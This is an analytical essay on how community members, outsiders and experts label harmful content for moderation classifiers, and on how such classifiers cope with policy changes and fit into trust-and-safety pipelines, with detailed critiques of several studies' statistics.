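People who want in-group labels often worry that outsiders will overlook harm, as sighted people might overlook the problem with a blindfold. On these posts, however, training on members' labels would mostly make a classifier more lenient. Both patterns are plausible because an outsider can recognize a rude or clumsy mention of a group without knowing that members wouldn't mind it, but needs specialist knowledge to notice that someone is holding a guide cane wrongly.

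The question may also have made outsiders stricter. Wang and colleagues asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. Participants consistently rated the harm to others higher. A non-Muslim who rates a post about Muslims is estimating harm to other people, while a Muslim labeller is partly reporting a personal reaction. This difference could explain some of the gap between the two groups.

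Labellers also disagreed a great deal overall. Suvarna and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. At that average, if each rating were a yes-or-no vote, two three-person panels from the same group would reach different majority verdicts on roughly 23% of posts. Much of the 27.5% could therefore be ordinary disagreement between individuals. The 23% estimate would be lower if members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Membership does seem to matter, since random disagreement wouldn't make outsiders stricter about most groups, and the differences in ratings were statistically significant. But the effect is probably smaller than 27.5% suggests.

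Adding context did not reliably reduce disagreement between members and outsiders. The researchers had GPT-4o write a conversation around many of the posts. With the conversation included, the two groups of raters disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups.

### Where the improvement came from

Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,153 posts, changing only whose labels they used. They tested each copy on the other 669 posts, treating the in-group labels as correct.

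| Classifier | Labels used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | None from this dataset | 63.6% |
| Llama | None | 64.3% |
| Llama | Out-group | 72.3% |
| Llama | Pooled (both groups) | 74.9% |
| Llama | In-group | 75.2% |

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right about 60% of the time. OpenAI's tool was right only slightly more often. It missed most of the toxic posts, so its F1 was 0.32, well below the 0.57 a classifier would get by flagging everything.

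Fine-tuning on in-group labels improved Llama's accuracy by 10.9 points. Fine-tuning on only out-group labels improved it by 8.0 points, nearly three-quarters as much. The 2.9-point difference is about 19 of the 669 test posts.

Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group labels should be the gold standard for detecting toxicity, and they suggest that mixing in other people's labels dilutes the information. But in-group labels beat pooled ones by only about two test posts, which is no evidence of dilution. The comparison with out-group labels is more suggestive but still uncertain. If the models trained on in-group and out-group labels gave different answers on 15% of the test posts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.5 points, and a gap of 2.9 points would be on the edge of statistical significance. Any variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty,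 and the researchers report only one accuracy figure for each set of labels.

Outsiders' labels probably worked so well because they mostly matched members' labels. The two groups agreed on 72.5% of posts, which is almost exactly the accuracy of the model trained on outsiders' labels.

Llama's F1 score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 after it was trained on labels from in-group members. If 40% of the test posts were toxic, these figures imply that the model's recall stayed at about 0.80 while the share of harmless posts it flagged fell from about 47% to 27%. The untrained model was far too strict, and outsiders' labels could correct much of that even though outsiders were stricter than members.

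Some of what the model learned wasn't specific to the eight groups. After fine-tuning, its F1 on a test of Facebook's hate speech policy also rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76.

The experiment may also understate the value of in-group labels, because overall accuracy includes the posts on which members and outsiders agreed, where it makes no difference whose labels the model learned. If about 184 of the 669 test posts were disputed, and the whole 19-post advantage came from those posts, in-group labels would have improved accuracy on them by about 10 percentage points. That would matter a lot to a community that wanted its own classifier because of such posts. Suvarna and colleagues did not report accuracy on the disputed posts separately.

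The pooled labels had an advantage too, because they combined six ratings per post while the in-group labels combined three. Extra ratings reduce random error, which may have made up for the outsiders' different standard. Collecting six in-group ratings per post would make the comparison fairer. Until someone tries that, a community with few members willing to label posts has little reason to reject outsiders' help with the training data. It has more reason to insist that members label the test data, since the test labels define what counts as correct.

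All the posts are synthetic. The researchers took 2,520 statements from an existing collection of machine-generated text about minorities, and GPT-4o wrote the surrounding conversations for the other 4,302 items. In-group reviewers judged about 86% of the conversations good enough to keep. Machine-written statements probably contain little of the dialect, in-jokes and reclaimed words that members understand better than outsiders, so in-group labels might help more on real posts from a community's own forum. Many test items may also share a statement with a training item and differ only in the conversation around it. The researchers kept the training and test posts separate, but don't say whether they kept all versions of a statement in the same set. If they didn't, the reported accuracy of all three fine-tuned models is too high.

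The results for individual groups are even less certain, because each group had only about 84 test posts on average. For posts about Jewish people, the model trained on in-group labels was 67.9% accurate. Flagging nothing would have been about 67% accurate, since a third of those posts in the dataset were toxic. The model did much better on posts about women, with 85.0% accuracy.

### Labels from five kinds of people

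*Improving hate speech detection with large language models* (Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, 2026) compared five groups of labellers who were not selected for belonging to the group under attack. They labelled 494 German-language comments from two Swiss newspapers' websites, including comments that moderators had hidden or deleted. At least three people from each group classified each comment as hate speech (an attack on a group), toxic but not aimed at a group, or harmless, and the majority label became the answer for that group of labellers.

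| Group | People | Agreement within the group (alpha, harmful or harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained research assistants | 3 | 0.51 |
| Activists from a women's rights organisation | 107 | 0.46 |
| Crowd workers from Prolific | 53 | 0.39 |
| Citizen scientists (volunteers) | 24 | 0.34 |
| Crowd workers from Appen, a labelling company | 17 | 0.08 |

Three of the study's authors labelled the comments separately, agreed on almost 80% of them, and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. Their final labels, which served as the standard, marked 238 comments as harmful.

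Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.79 at separating harmful comments from harmless ones, compared with 0.65 for flagging every comment. It caught 226 of the 238 harmful comments but also flagged 106 of the 256 harmless ones. Only the research assistants, with an F1 of 0.84, matched the experts' labels better than the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 or 250 comments, using one group's labels at a time. Only the research assistants' labels reliably helped. The best fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.83, an improvement that came mostly from flagging fewer harmless comments. That improvement is small for a test with fewer than 500 comments, though the best score on the harder three-way task also rose, from 0.65 to 0.71. The citizen scientists' labels barely changed the model's performance. The activists' labels raised its precision but lowered its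 recall so much that its F1 fell below its score before fine-tuning.

Umansky and colleagues conclude that labels help only when the people who supply them recognise hate speech better than the untrained model does. A community could check this before collecting hundreds of labels by asking a few trusted members to agree on answers for 100 items, then comparing the proposed labellers' answers and an untrained model's answers with those. If the labellers do no better than the model, their labels are unlikely to improve it. Passing the check doesn't guarantee success. The disability experts in the study by Xu and colleagues matched each other's labels on the blind pictures far better than any untrained model matched them, yet fine-tuning small models on those labels failed.

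The activists may instead have shared a narrower definition of harm than the experts. Of the five groups, they had the highest precision and the lowest recall, so they flagged the fewest comments, and they agreed with each other almost as often as the research assistants did. Umansky and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of quality. They suggest that the activists labelled too infrequently to settle on a consistent standard, and that people with a high threshold for hate speech may have decided many of the majority votes. Either explanation could be right, but a test that takes the researchers' labels as correct can't distinguish a poor labeller from a competent one who disagrees with the researchers.

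The same problem affects the comparison between members and outsiders. Suvarna and colleagues tested models against in-group labels, and the model trained on in-group labels did best. Umansky and colleagues tested against experts' labels, and the best model learned from labels by research assistants whom they had trained. In both cases, the best training labels came from the people most likely to share the standard used in the test. These results are useful to a community that has already decided whose judgement counts, but they don't show whose judgement should count.

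In all three studies, knowledge or personal experience of a subject seems to make people more selective about what they call hateful, at least in text. Waseem's crowd workers in 2016 called more tweets hate speech than the activists did, outsiders in ModelCitizens were stricter than members about most groups, and the Swiss activists flagged the fewest comments of any group. Suvarna and colleagues note that ignorance of dialect and reclaimed language has biased hate speech classifiers against the minorities they were supposed to protect. A classifier trained on ordinary crowd labels may therefore remove posts by a community's own members.

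### Experts as stand-ins for members

Xu and colleagues had researchers label the disability pictures so that community members would not have to see them. They cite warnings that repeated exposure to very negative AI-generated images can harm people's mental health, and that members may find the work exploitative. They call this division of labour "an ethical safeguard rather than an exclusionary practice".

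These are good reasons. A person with dwarfism who labels 1,200 pictures would see hundreds in which an image generator had replaced people like them with people of average height.

But no community members labelled the pictures that the experts labelled, so Xu and colleagues cannot measure how often the two groups' judgements differ. The guidelines make disagreement less likely but don't rule it out, because someone still has to decide whether a particular cane is in an unnatural position or a particular face looks childish.

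Braille devices are an example of what experts might miss. The guideline for pictures of blind people prohibits those in which a braille device has no visible braille or its user couldn't read it by touch. The representative of the Kenyan blind organisation rated pictures for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, and would give a high rating to a picture of a blind learner using a device with both hands in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device was badly drawn. An expert applying the guideline might mark the same picture as harmful. A picture can represent people well overall and still contain a harmful detail, but a classifier trained on the experts' labels might reject pictures that the community would be happy to see.

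Outsiders' judgement can still affect the labels when members do the rating. In that study, the researchers decided which pictures were too offensive to show the representatives, and reran the prompts for those pictures up to ten times each to get better ones. The representatives therefore had little chance to say whether they agreed about the worst cases. They might have found some of the withheld pictures merely silly, or objected to others that the researchers let through.

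Members can also label harmful material under better conditions. Suvarna and colleagues gave their labellers content warnings and a guide to mental health resources, paid them at least $16 an hour, and kept each task to about 25 minutes. Each person gave about 50 ratings on average. At that rate, 24 members could label 1,200 pictures once, whereas five experts sharing all 2,400 disability pictures equally would label 480 each. Spreading the work limits how much harmful material each person sees, but more people then have to learn the same standard, and their labels may be less consistent.

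A community could instead have experts label the training data and a few willing members label perhaps 150 items for the test. The experts would label the test items too. If the experts agreed with the members about as often as the members agreed with each other, the experts' labels would be an adequate substitute. If the experts kept making the same mistake, such as rejecting every imperfect braille device, the community could correct the guideline before they labelled the rest. Members would see only a small part of the harmful material, and their labels would still determine whether the classifier passed.

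### Choosing the labellers

Suvarna and colleagues used the details people had given Prolific to choose in-group annotators. This is quick, but a person who ticks a box for an identity doesn't necessarily represent others who share it. In ModelCitizens, 90% of the Jewish labellers were men, and 93% of the labellers for posts about women were Christian. Jewish women and Muslim women might have labelled some of these posts differently. Suvarna and colleagues warn that a single score for a group hides the range of views within it.

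Wang and colleagues recruited a varied group of people to fill 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. They required no specialist knowledge and did not claim that the sample represented the population. This design can show how judgements vary between those categories, but disability wasn't one of them. Recruiting this way would include blind people or people with dwarfism only by chance, and only if the task was accessible to them. A community definition usually requires deliberately recruiting the people it concerns.

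An organisation can instead appoint someone to label on its behalf. The Kenyan blind organisation represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges, and its representative consulted over 50 members before rating any pictures. This gives the labels a basis that self-reported identity can't provide, although one person's ratings still reflect personal habits and mistakes. The question also has to suit the labeller. The representatives in that study had trouble comparing different faults, such as an adult who looks like a child and a picture with no visible disability, so the researchers asked for one overall rating of each picture.

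*Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a representative sample of a region's whole population label the training data, in effect holding an opinion poll on each post. All platforms in the region would then train on the same public dataset instead of private ones with undisclosed labels. The pilot, for an intergovernmental initiative called the Global Partnership on AI, concerned political hate speech in India before elections. It used only small numbers of labellers because its purpose was to develop the method.

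Labellers in the Indian pilot choose whether a platform should remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or show it to more people. This makes them weigh free speech against harm each time. Labellers in ModelCitizens rated only how toxic a post was to its target. Someone might find a post deeply offensive and still want it to stay up, so the two questions can produce different labels from the same person.

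A representative sample suits political speech because everyone has a stake in what people may say before an election, but it is a poor way to learn what harms a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative panel of 100 people will include about five of its members, and their votes can change the result by at most five percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues would train the classifier to predict the whole spread of opinion instead of the majority view, which at least records the minority's objections. But they also suggest that platforms moderate more leniently when disagreement is high, so that debate can continue. If only the targeted group and its supporters recognised an insult, this leniency could allow it to stay up. A platform could reduce this risk by asking members of the targeted group how harmful a post is and a wider sample what to do about it.

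Professional knowledge doesn't settle who needs protection either. The Shorenstein Center's *Ethical Scaling* (2022) describes a meeting of fact-checkers who were choosing labels for extreme speech. One from India said that a right-wing group is a numerical minority in Kerala and that members of the communist party often attack it online, and asked whether to label these attacks as exclusionary speech because their target was a minority. Someone without local knowledge might never have raised the question. But the answer depends on whether the definition protects groups that are few in number or groups that lack power, and a labeller shouldn't have to decide that alone for each post.

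## What happens when the definition changes

A classifier that has learned a community's definition of harm may need to apply a different one a year later. Norms shift, as when members of a group start using an old slur for themselves. Companies revise their rules, as Meta did with its hateful conduct policy in January 2025. Image generators also create a need for new rules, because they make mistakes that don't occur in photographs. Xu and colleagues mention generators that draw a wheelchair user's legs as wheels. Hardly anyone would have thought to prohibit that before it happened, and a rule against it will be unnecessary once generators stop doing it.

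Dropping a rule makes less work for a community's labellers than adding one. The disability experts recorded which of the six harms each picture contained, so if the community dropped its rule on eye coverings, software could relabel every picture that broke only that rule. If the community added a rule, someone would have to look again at every picture labelled safe. A community that expects to revise its guideline should therefore record the reason for each label.

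### Dropping or adding one harm

Xu and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned models could follow a revised guideline without retraining. They simulated the revisions by relabelling existing pictures. Four versions of the blind guideline each left out one harm: distorted bodies, eye coverings, misplaced guide canes or badly drawn braille devices. One version of the dwarfism guideline left out the rule against showing adults as children.

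In the removal test, models trained under the full guideline received the shortened one in their prompts. The researchers then measured how well the models detected the remaining harms. Relabelling changes the share of harmful pictures, which makes overall F1 scores hard to compare, so they calculated a separate F1 for each harm. They expressed the difference as:

relative change = (new F1 − old F1) / (old F1 + 0.05)

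The added 0.05 stops very low scores from producing huge percentages. If F1 rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the ordinary percentage change is 200%, but this measure gives 33%. A fall from 0.20 to 0.15 counts as 20% instead of 25%.

The addition test used only the blind guideline. Models trained under a shortened version received the full one.

| Model | Average change in detecting other harms, one harm removed | Average change, one harm added |
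|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 0.5B | 16% | 23% |
| LLaVA 7B | 23% | 29% |
| Qwen 3B | 20% | 18% |
| Qwen 7B | 22% | 25% |

The rules for these other harms had not changed, so ideally every figure would be zero. The averages appear to count rises and falls alike, so they measure instability, not necessarily decline. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying changes in F1 were often small. These models were also already poor at separating harmful from harmless pictures of blind people. The experiment had no control, such as a guideline with the same rules in a different order, so some of the instability might occur with any change to the prompt.

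After the researchers removed a harm from the guideline, the models cited it much less often but still wrongly flagged some pictures for it. When the researchers added a harm, every model except Qwen 3B was noticeably worse at detecting it than a model trained on it from the start.

The addition test may be harder than dealing with a new kind of fault. To remove a harm from the training data, the researchers kept the pictures and relabelled them as safe. A model that had to start flagging eye coverings had therefore trained on ten pictures in which eye coverings were the only fault, all labelled safe. That resembles a community changing its mind, whereas if a new generator started making an unfamiliar mistake, the model would have no old labels that contradicted the new rule.

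The researchers conclude that fine-tuned models may need frequent retraining. They also argue that in-context examples and question lists are easy to adapt, because someone can replace an example or delete a question. That is plausible, but they didn't test either method with a revised guideline. A model answers all the questions about a picture in one prompt, so deleting a question could affect its answers to the others.

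### One image under several policies

In July 2026, *PolicyShiftGuard* introduced a larger test, PolicyShiftBench, and two models trained to adapt to new policies. The benchmark has 28 policies in seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, copyright and brands, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text in images. Some policies resemble community definitions. One, meant for sites such as Japanese hot-spring booking services, prohibits tattoos but allows alcohol. Another, for religious dietary communities, prohibits pork and alcohol but allows tattoos, so a picture of a tattooed bather breaks only the hot-spring policy.

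Each prompt contains seven policies, one from each category, and the model should block an image that breaks any of them. The 2,000 cases use 265 images, so each image appears about 7.5 times on average, with different sets of policies. For all but three images, the right answer is "block" in some cases and "allow" in others.

To label the images, three AI models answered factual questions about each one, such as whether anyone had a visible tattoo. Software took the majority answer to each question and applied each policy as a logical rule. This makes the labels consistent, but it works only for policies that can be expressed as combinations of yes-or-no facts. In an audit, reviewers considered 95% of the labels reasonable. People who judged the images without knowing the answers were right 88% to 90% of the time.

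The main measure is a flip score, the share of policy-flip pairs in which the model is right under both policies. Suppose an image appears under two policies that allow it and one from the same category that blocks it. The blocking policy forms a pair with each of the other two. A model that is right about the blocking policy and only one of the others gets one of the two pairs right, for a score of 50%. The benchmark averages these scores over the images and categories that have such pairs.

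A model can get a reasonable F1 score without following the policy at all. Half of the cases should be blocked, so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of 0.67 and a flip score of zero. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a general-purpose model, had an average F1 of 0.61 and a flip score of only 2%. Its accuracy was 51%, about what it would get by ignoring the policies and blocking most images.

### Training on matched pairs

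The two PolicyShiftGuard models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training had two stages. The first used 3,000 cases with the policies in random order and under random identifiers, so that a model couldn't memorise where a rule usually appeared. The second used 1,908 matched pairs. Each pair combined one image and category with two policies, one that blocked the image and one that allowed it.

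CoPE's developers also trained their model on the same content under contradictory policies. PolicyShiftGuard's training adds a penalty that compares the two halves of a pair directly:

penalty = max(0, m − (score under the blocking policy − score under the allowing policy))

Here the score is how strongly the model favours "block", and m is the gap the developers want between the two scores. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 1. A model whose scores don't depend on the policy gives both halves the same score, so its penalty is always the full 1.

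This penalty mattered more than the extra data. The 7B model's average F1 was 0.73 after the first stage. Training on the same pairs in the second stage raised it to 0.77 with the penalty and lowered it to 0.59 without it.

Half of the test cases used 16 policies that had appeared in training, and the other half used 12 unseen ones.

| Model | F1, familiar policies | Flip score, familiar | F1, unseen policies | Flip score, unseen |
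|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0.67 | 0% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before training | 0.29 | 9.5% | 0.12 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 42.7% | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 45.4% | 0.74 | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 0.86 | 79.0% | 0.48 | 50.5% |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 0.87 | 73.8% | 0.67 | 70.4% |

("Familiar" refers to the PolicyShiftGuard models' training. The benchmark's developers did not train the other models on any of these policies.)

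Both trained models did very well on familiar policies, but the 3B model's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.48 on unseen ones. It had learned more about the 16 familiar policies than about how to follow a new one. The matched pairs helped the 7B model more. Between the first and second stages, its F1 on unseen policies rose from 0.58 to 0.67, while the 3B model's rose from 0.46 to 0.48.

Gemini 3 Flash beat the 7B model on unseen policies by F1, 0.74 to 0.67, but did worse on flip score. A single privacy policy accounts for much of the disagreement between the two metrics. This policy, for a bank's identity checks, blocks every image that does not contain an identity document or bank card, whereas the privacy policies used in training block images that do. Gemini was right on 92% of the 150 cases that tested the bank's policy, and the 7B model on 15%. On the other 850 cases, the 7B model was more accurate,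 at 79.5% to Gemini's 75.9%. The flip score probably leaves out the bank's policy, because there is no other unseen privacy policy to pair it with.

Training on many policies therefore taught the 7B model to handle new rules of a familiar form, but not a rule that reverses the usual logic. Some communities need such rules because they object to content that lacks something. The most common harm in the dwarfism pictures was the absence of anyone with dwarfism, and a forum that accepts only photographs of birds has a similar rule. A community with this kind of rule should test it on a general-purpose model such as Gemini before choosing a specialised one, even though Gemini took about six seconds per image and the 7B model took a sixth of a second.

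### Training on one level of strictness

Most communities would train a classifier only on their own policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on one policy affects a model's ability to follow others. Its benchmark from March 2026, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images. In each pair, an AI image editor made one image from the other by removing the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five policies, from L1, which allows everything in the test, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss and under which 59% of the images count as harmful.

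The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on one policy each and tested each copy on all five, with the relevant policy in the prompt. The L1 column reports accuracy because no image is harmful under that policy, and the other columns report F1.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
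| Fine-tuning on L4 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot generalise across policies, but their most dramatic result is the weakest evidence for this because it comes from a model trained on only one kind of label, which no community would do. Under L1 every image is safe, so the model fine-tuned on it learned to answer "safe" regardless of the prompt.

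The other results are more mixed. Fine-tuning on L4 cut the F1 on the stricter L5 from 0.70 to 0.58. After fine-tuning on L5, the model classified about eight fewer images correctly on L1, while its accuracy on L2 barely changed and its scores on L3 and L4 rose slightly. A community that slightly relaxes a strict guideline may therefore be able to keep its model for a while, but it would have to test the model to be sure.

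Reinforcement learning did less damage than fine-tuning but also taught the model less. After training on L5, the model's F1 on that policy was 0.73 with reinforcement learning and 0.84 with fine-tuning. Blocking every image would have scored about 0.74. The model trained with reinforcement learning may have stayed flexible partly because it had learned so little.

### Editing past cases instead of the model

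A classifier can also keep its definition of harm outside the model, in a library of past decisions. *Case as Judge*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), describes a system of this kind called CaseLaw. It works in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap turns each post into a structured summary that quotes the most suspicious passages and states the topic, main claim and style of expression.
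2. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that software can measure how similar two posts are.
3. The software finds the 16 most similar cases in the library. Each one votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. Cases in which the harm is only implied have to be a closer match.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies to vote, a person reviews the post.

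When the policy changes, moderators find the affected cases by keyword and by similarity, then relabel them. The models and the prompt stay the same.

The researchers tested the system on 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions. One covers expressions of sadness that aren't hostile, such as regret over a lost relationship. Another covers factual statements about one person that don't generalise to all men or all women. The exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts.

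| Method | Average recall before the change | Average recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Examples from a library that stays the same | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Class-RAG (a fine-tuned model that also consults similar cases) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| CaseLaw | 0.84 | 0.83 |

CaseLaw's performance hardly declined, but the comparison favours it because its library received the new labels, while the researchers do not say that they retrained the fine-tuned model. A model that was right on 77% of posts and kept giving the same answers after the change would still be right on about 77% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same, or 62% of all posts. It would also get a few of the posts with changed labels right by luck. The fine-tuned model's 0.66 is not much higher. The table therefore shows how much worse a fine-tuned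 model does if it is not retrained after a policy change, but not whether relabelling a library works better than retraining on the same new labels.

The labels also take the most work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in the library needed new labels. The experiment seems to have updated all of them, whereas moderators searching by keyword and similarity would miss some. CaseLaw also works less well with a small library, with an average F1 of 0.64 for 1,000 cases compared with 0.84 for the full 40,000. A forum would also need something like NoteCap, which took 100,000 annotated posts to train, although its training didn't depend on any one policy.

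### Choosing a method for the expected changes

If a community expects to add exceptions or drop rules, a written policy in the prompt is the quickest to revise, but the model may not follow the revision. On unseen policies, Gemini 3 Flash got both halves of a pair right only 56% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Newer models may do better, and a community can check by running a few dozen items under the old and new wording.

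Fine-tuning on one definition suits rules that rarely change. Retraining needn't require much computing, since the second stage of training for the 7B model took 41 minutes on four data-centre chips. Dropping a rule may require no new labelling if the community has recorded its reasons. Adding a prohibition takes more work, and the classifier will probably miss much of what the new rule covers until the community relabels its data and retrains the model. Training on matched pairs can make a model more adaptable, but it requires many policies, so it is a job for the developer of a shared model.

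A case library is most useful when moderators agree that some old decisions were wrong but can't state the new rule, because they can simply relabel those cases. It is less useful for a new kind of fault, because it has no similar cases until someone adds them. Moderators can write a rule for a new fault on the day it appears, but the rule only works if the model can detect that fault in a picture.

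No community wrote the policies in the three larger tests. Researchers wrote those in PolicyShiftBench, Google's Gemini generated those in SafeEditBench, and industry safety experts wrote CaseLaw's exemptions. This shows in PolicyShiftBench's policy for religious diets, which covers halal and kosher rules together and prohibits alcohol, giving only an Islamic reason. Wine is part of Jewish ritual, so a Jewish community would be unlikely to write such a rule.

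The simulated changes were also unusually tidy, because each new policy was complete from the start and everyone knew when it took effect. In a real community, members may start judging posts differently long before anyone edits the guideline, and some may reject the edit. The Kenyan organisation for blind learners added farming to the themes it wanted in pictures only after its representative met blind farmers. A more realistic experiment would follow a community through a revision like this and ask the same members to label the same items before and after it.

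## Community definitions in a trust and safety pipeline

A classifier that applies a community's definition of harm is only one part of a working system. The platform also has to decide which items the definition covers, what to do with flagged items and who hears complaints. One workable arrangement has seven steps:

1. A general classifier checks every item against the common minimum, such as the ban on child sexual abuse material. No community can waive this check.
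2. A router, which can be a simple rule or a small model, decides whether any community's guideline covers the item. Most items go no further.
3. A community classifier scores the items that the router sends it. It can be a general model with the guideline in its prompt or a fine-tuned model.
4. The platform compares the score with thresholds that it chose using the community's own test items.
5. People review uncertain items and any decision with serious consequences.
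6. The person affected receives a reason and can appeal to someone who did not make the decision.
7. The platform records which dated version of the guideline it applied, and the community studies the reversed decisions when it next revises the text.

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a blind leatherworker and the generator adds a blindfold. The general classifier passes the result. The router finds the word "blind" in the request and sends the picture to the community classifier, which gives it a score of 0.85. This is above the threshold of 0.6 that the community chose for redrawing, so the generator makes another picture and the user never sees the first. Each week, a reviewer checks a sample of the rejected pictures for mistakes.

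### Why routing matters as much as accuracy

In the dwarfism test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o with a list of questions had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.66. Since 37.5% of the pictures were harmful, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the harmless ones:

0.95 × 0.375 × (1 − 0.66) / (0.66 × 0.625) = 0.29

If only 2% of pictures were harmful, the same classifier would flag 19 harmful and about 288 harmless pictures in every 1,000. Its precision would fall to about 6%, even though its error rates would stay the same.

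A router raises precision by keeping irrelevant items away from the classifier. Suppose a service makes 100,000 pictures, and users asked for a person with dwarfism in 1,000 of them. Of those, 375 break the guideline. The router passes on 95% of the relevant pictures and 1% of the others.

| Arrangement | Harmful pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
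| No router | 356 | 29,250 | 1% | 0.95 |
| No router, a tenth of the false alarms | 356 | 2,925 | 11% | 0.95 |
| Router, original classifier | 338 | 465 | 42% | 0.90 |

The router improves precision more than a tenfold cut in the classifier's false alarms would. This comparison understates the router's advantage, because without routing, a rule against leaving out the person with dwarfism would flag almost any landscape. But the router must itself reject nearly all irrelevant pictures. If it passed on 5% of them instead of 1%, precision would fall to about 17%. The router also limits recall, since the classifier never receives the pictures the router misses.

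The base rate has the same effect on real posts. With Bluesky's full policy, the four leading models that Majumdar and colleagues tested had a precision of 0.87 or 0.88 on a sample in which most posts were harmful, but only 0.31 to 0.55 on a random sample.

Routing content to the right community's definition is easiest for a forum, because its rules apply to everything posted there. An image generator can use the user's request, which is the only reliable clue when the problem is that the image leaves someone out. Routing is hardest for guidelines about how a group is portrayed on an open platform, because software has to identify the subject of a post before it can determine whether the guideline applies.

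User reports can help a platform find content that a community considers harmful. In its 2025 transparency report, Bluesky (2026) says it expanded its list of reporting reasons from 6 to 39 so that each report goes directly to a specialised team of moderators. A platform could add "misrepresents blind people" to such a list. Reports would still miss faults that most viewers don't notice, so the community would need its own members or a classifier to look for them.

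### One shared model or many adapters

A platform with many guidelines can use one model for all of them, including the relevant guideline with each item, or train a small LoRA adapter for each community. Adapters can share a base model, so a server can keep one copy of that model in memory and load each community's added parameters when needed.

| | One model reading guidelines | One adapter per community |
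|---|---|---|
| Setting up a community | Write the guideline and test it | Also collect labels and train |
| Cost and delay per item | Rise with the length of the guideline | Low if the prompt is short |
| Changing a rule | Edit the text and test again | Usually relabel, retrain and test again |
| Replacing the base model | Test every guideline again | Retrain and test every adapter |

A long guideline need not slow a classifier much. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 processed about 61 posts a minute with short label descriptions and 49 with Bluesky's full policy. At the slower rate, one copy of the model could check about 70,000 posts a day, more than most forums receive. Bluesky's users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, or nearly 3.9 million a day, which would require about 55 copies. If a router sent only 1% of those posts to the model, one copy would be enough.

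The bigger difference between per-community adapters and a shared model is upkeep. A platform with 200 adapters that changes its base model twice a year has to do 400 training runs a year, each of which could introduce new errors. With a shared model, one update can change decisions in all 200 communities at once. Either way, each community needs a fixed set of test items that the platform runs before any change goes live.

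A shared model with written guidelines is therefore the better starting point. An adapter makes sense for a community with heavy traffic, stable rules and enough labels, provided it outperforms the shared model with guidelines on that community's test.

A platform can also change a shared classifier's settings without changing its definitions. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open model that accepts a list of active harm categories and a threshold with each request, and answers 95% of requests within about 0.27 seconds. A creative-writing site could turn off the category for political content. But a community cannot use these settings to define a harm that isn't on the list, such as out-of-context blindfolds.

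### Bluesky's two layers

Bluesky has the best-documented system that combines a common policy with community labels. Its own moderation service applies to everyone by default. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, the September 2026 audit, analysed 10.6 million labels the service put on posts in 2025. The researchers also judged about 111 posts for each type of harm.

| Label | Applied mainly by | Median delay after posting | Precision | Default treatment |
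|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 5.5 seconds | 1.00 | Hide |
| Self-harm | Software | 10.2 seconds | 0.92 | Warn |
| Graphic media | Software | 4.9 seconds | 0.80 | Warn |
| Threat | People | 10.8 days | 0.89 | Hide |
| Intolerant | People | 13.0 days | 0.67 | Warn |
| Rude | People | 8.4 days | 0.51 | Hide |

The low precision for rudeness doesn't prove that Bluesky's moderators were wrong half the time, because 97% of the posts they had labeled rude were replies, and the researchers judged them without the rest of the conversation. The delays are a clearer problem, since most people who will ever read a reply have probably done so within a week.

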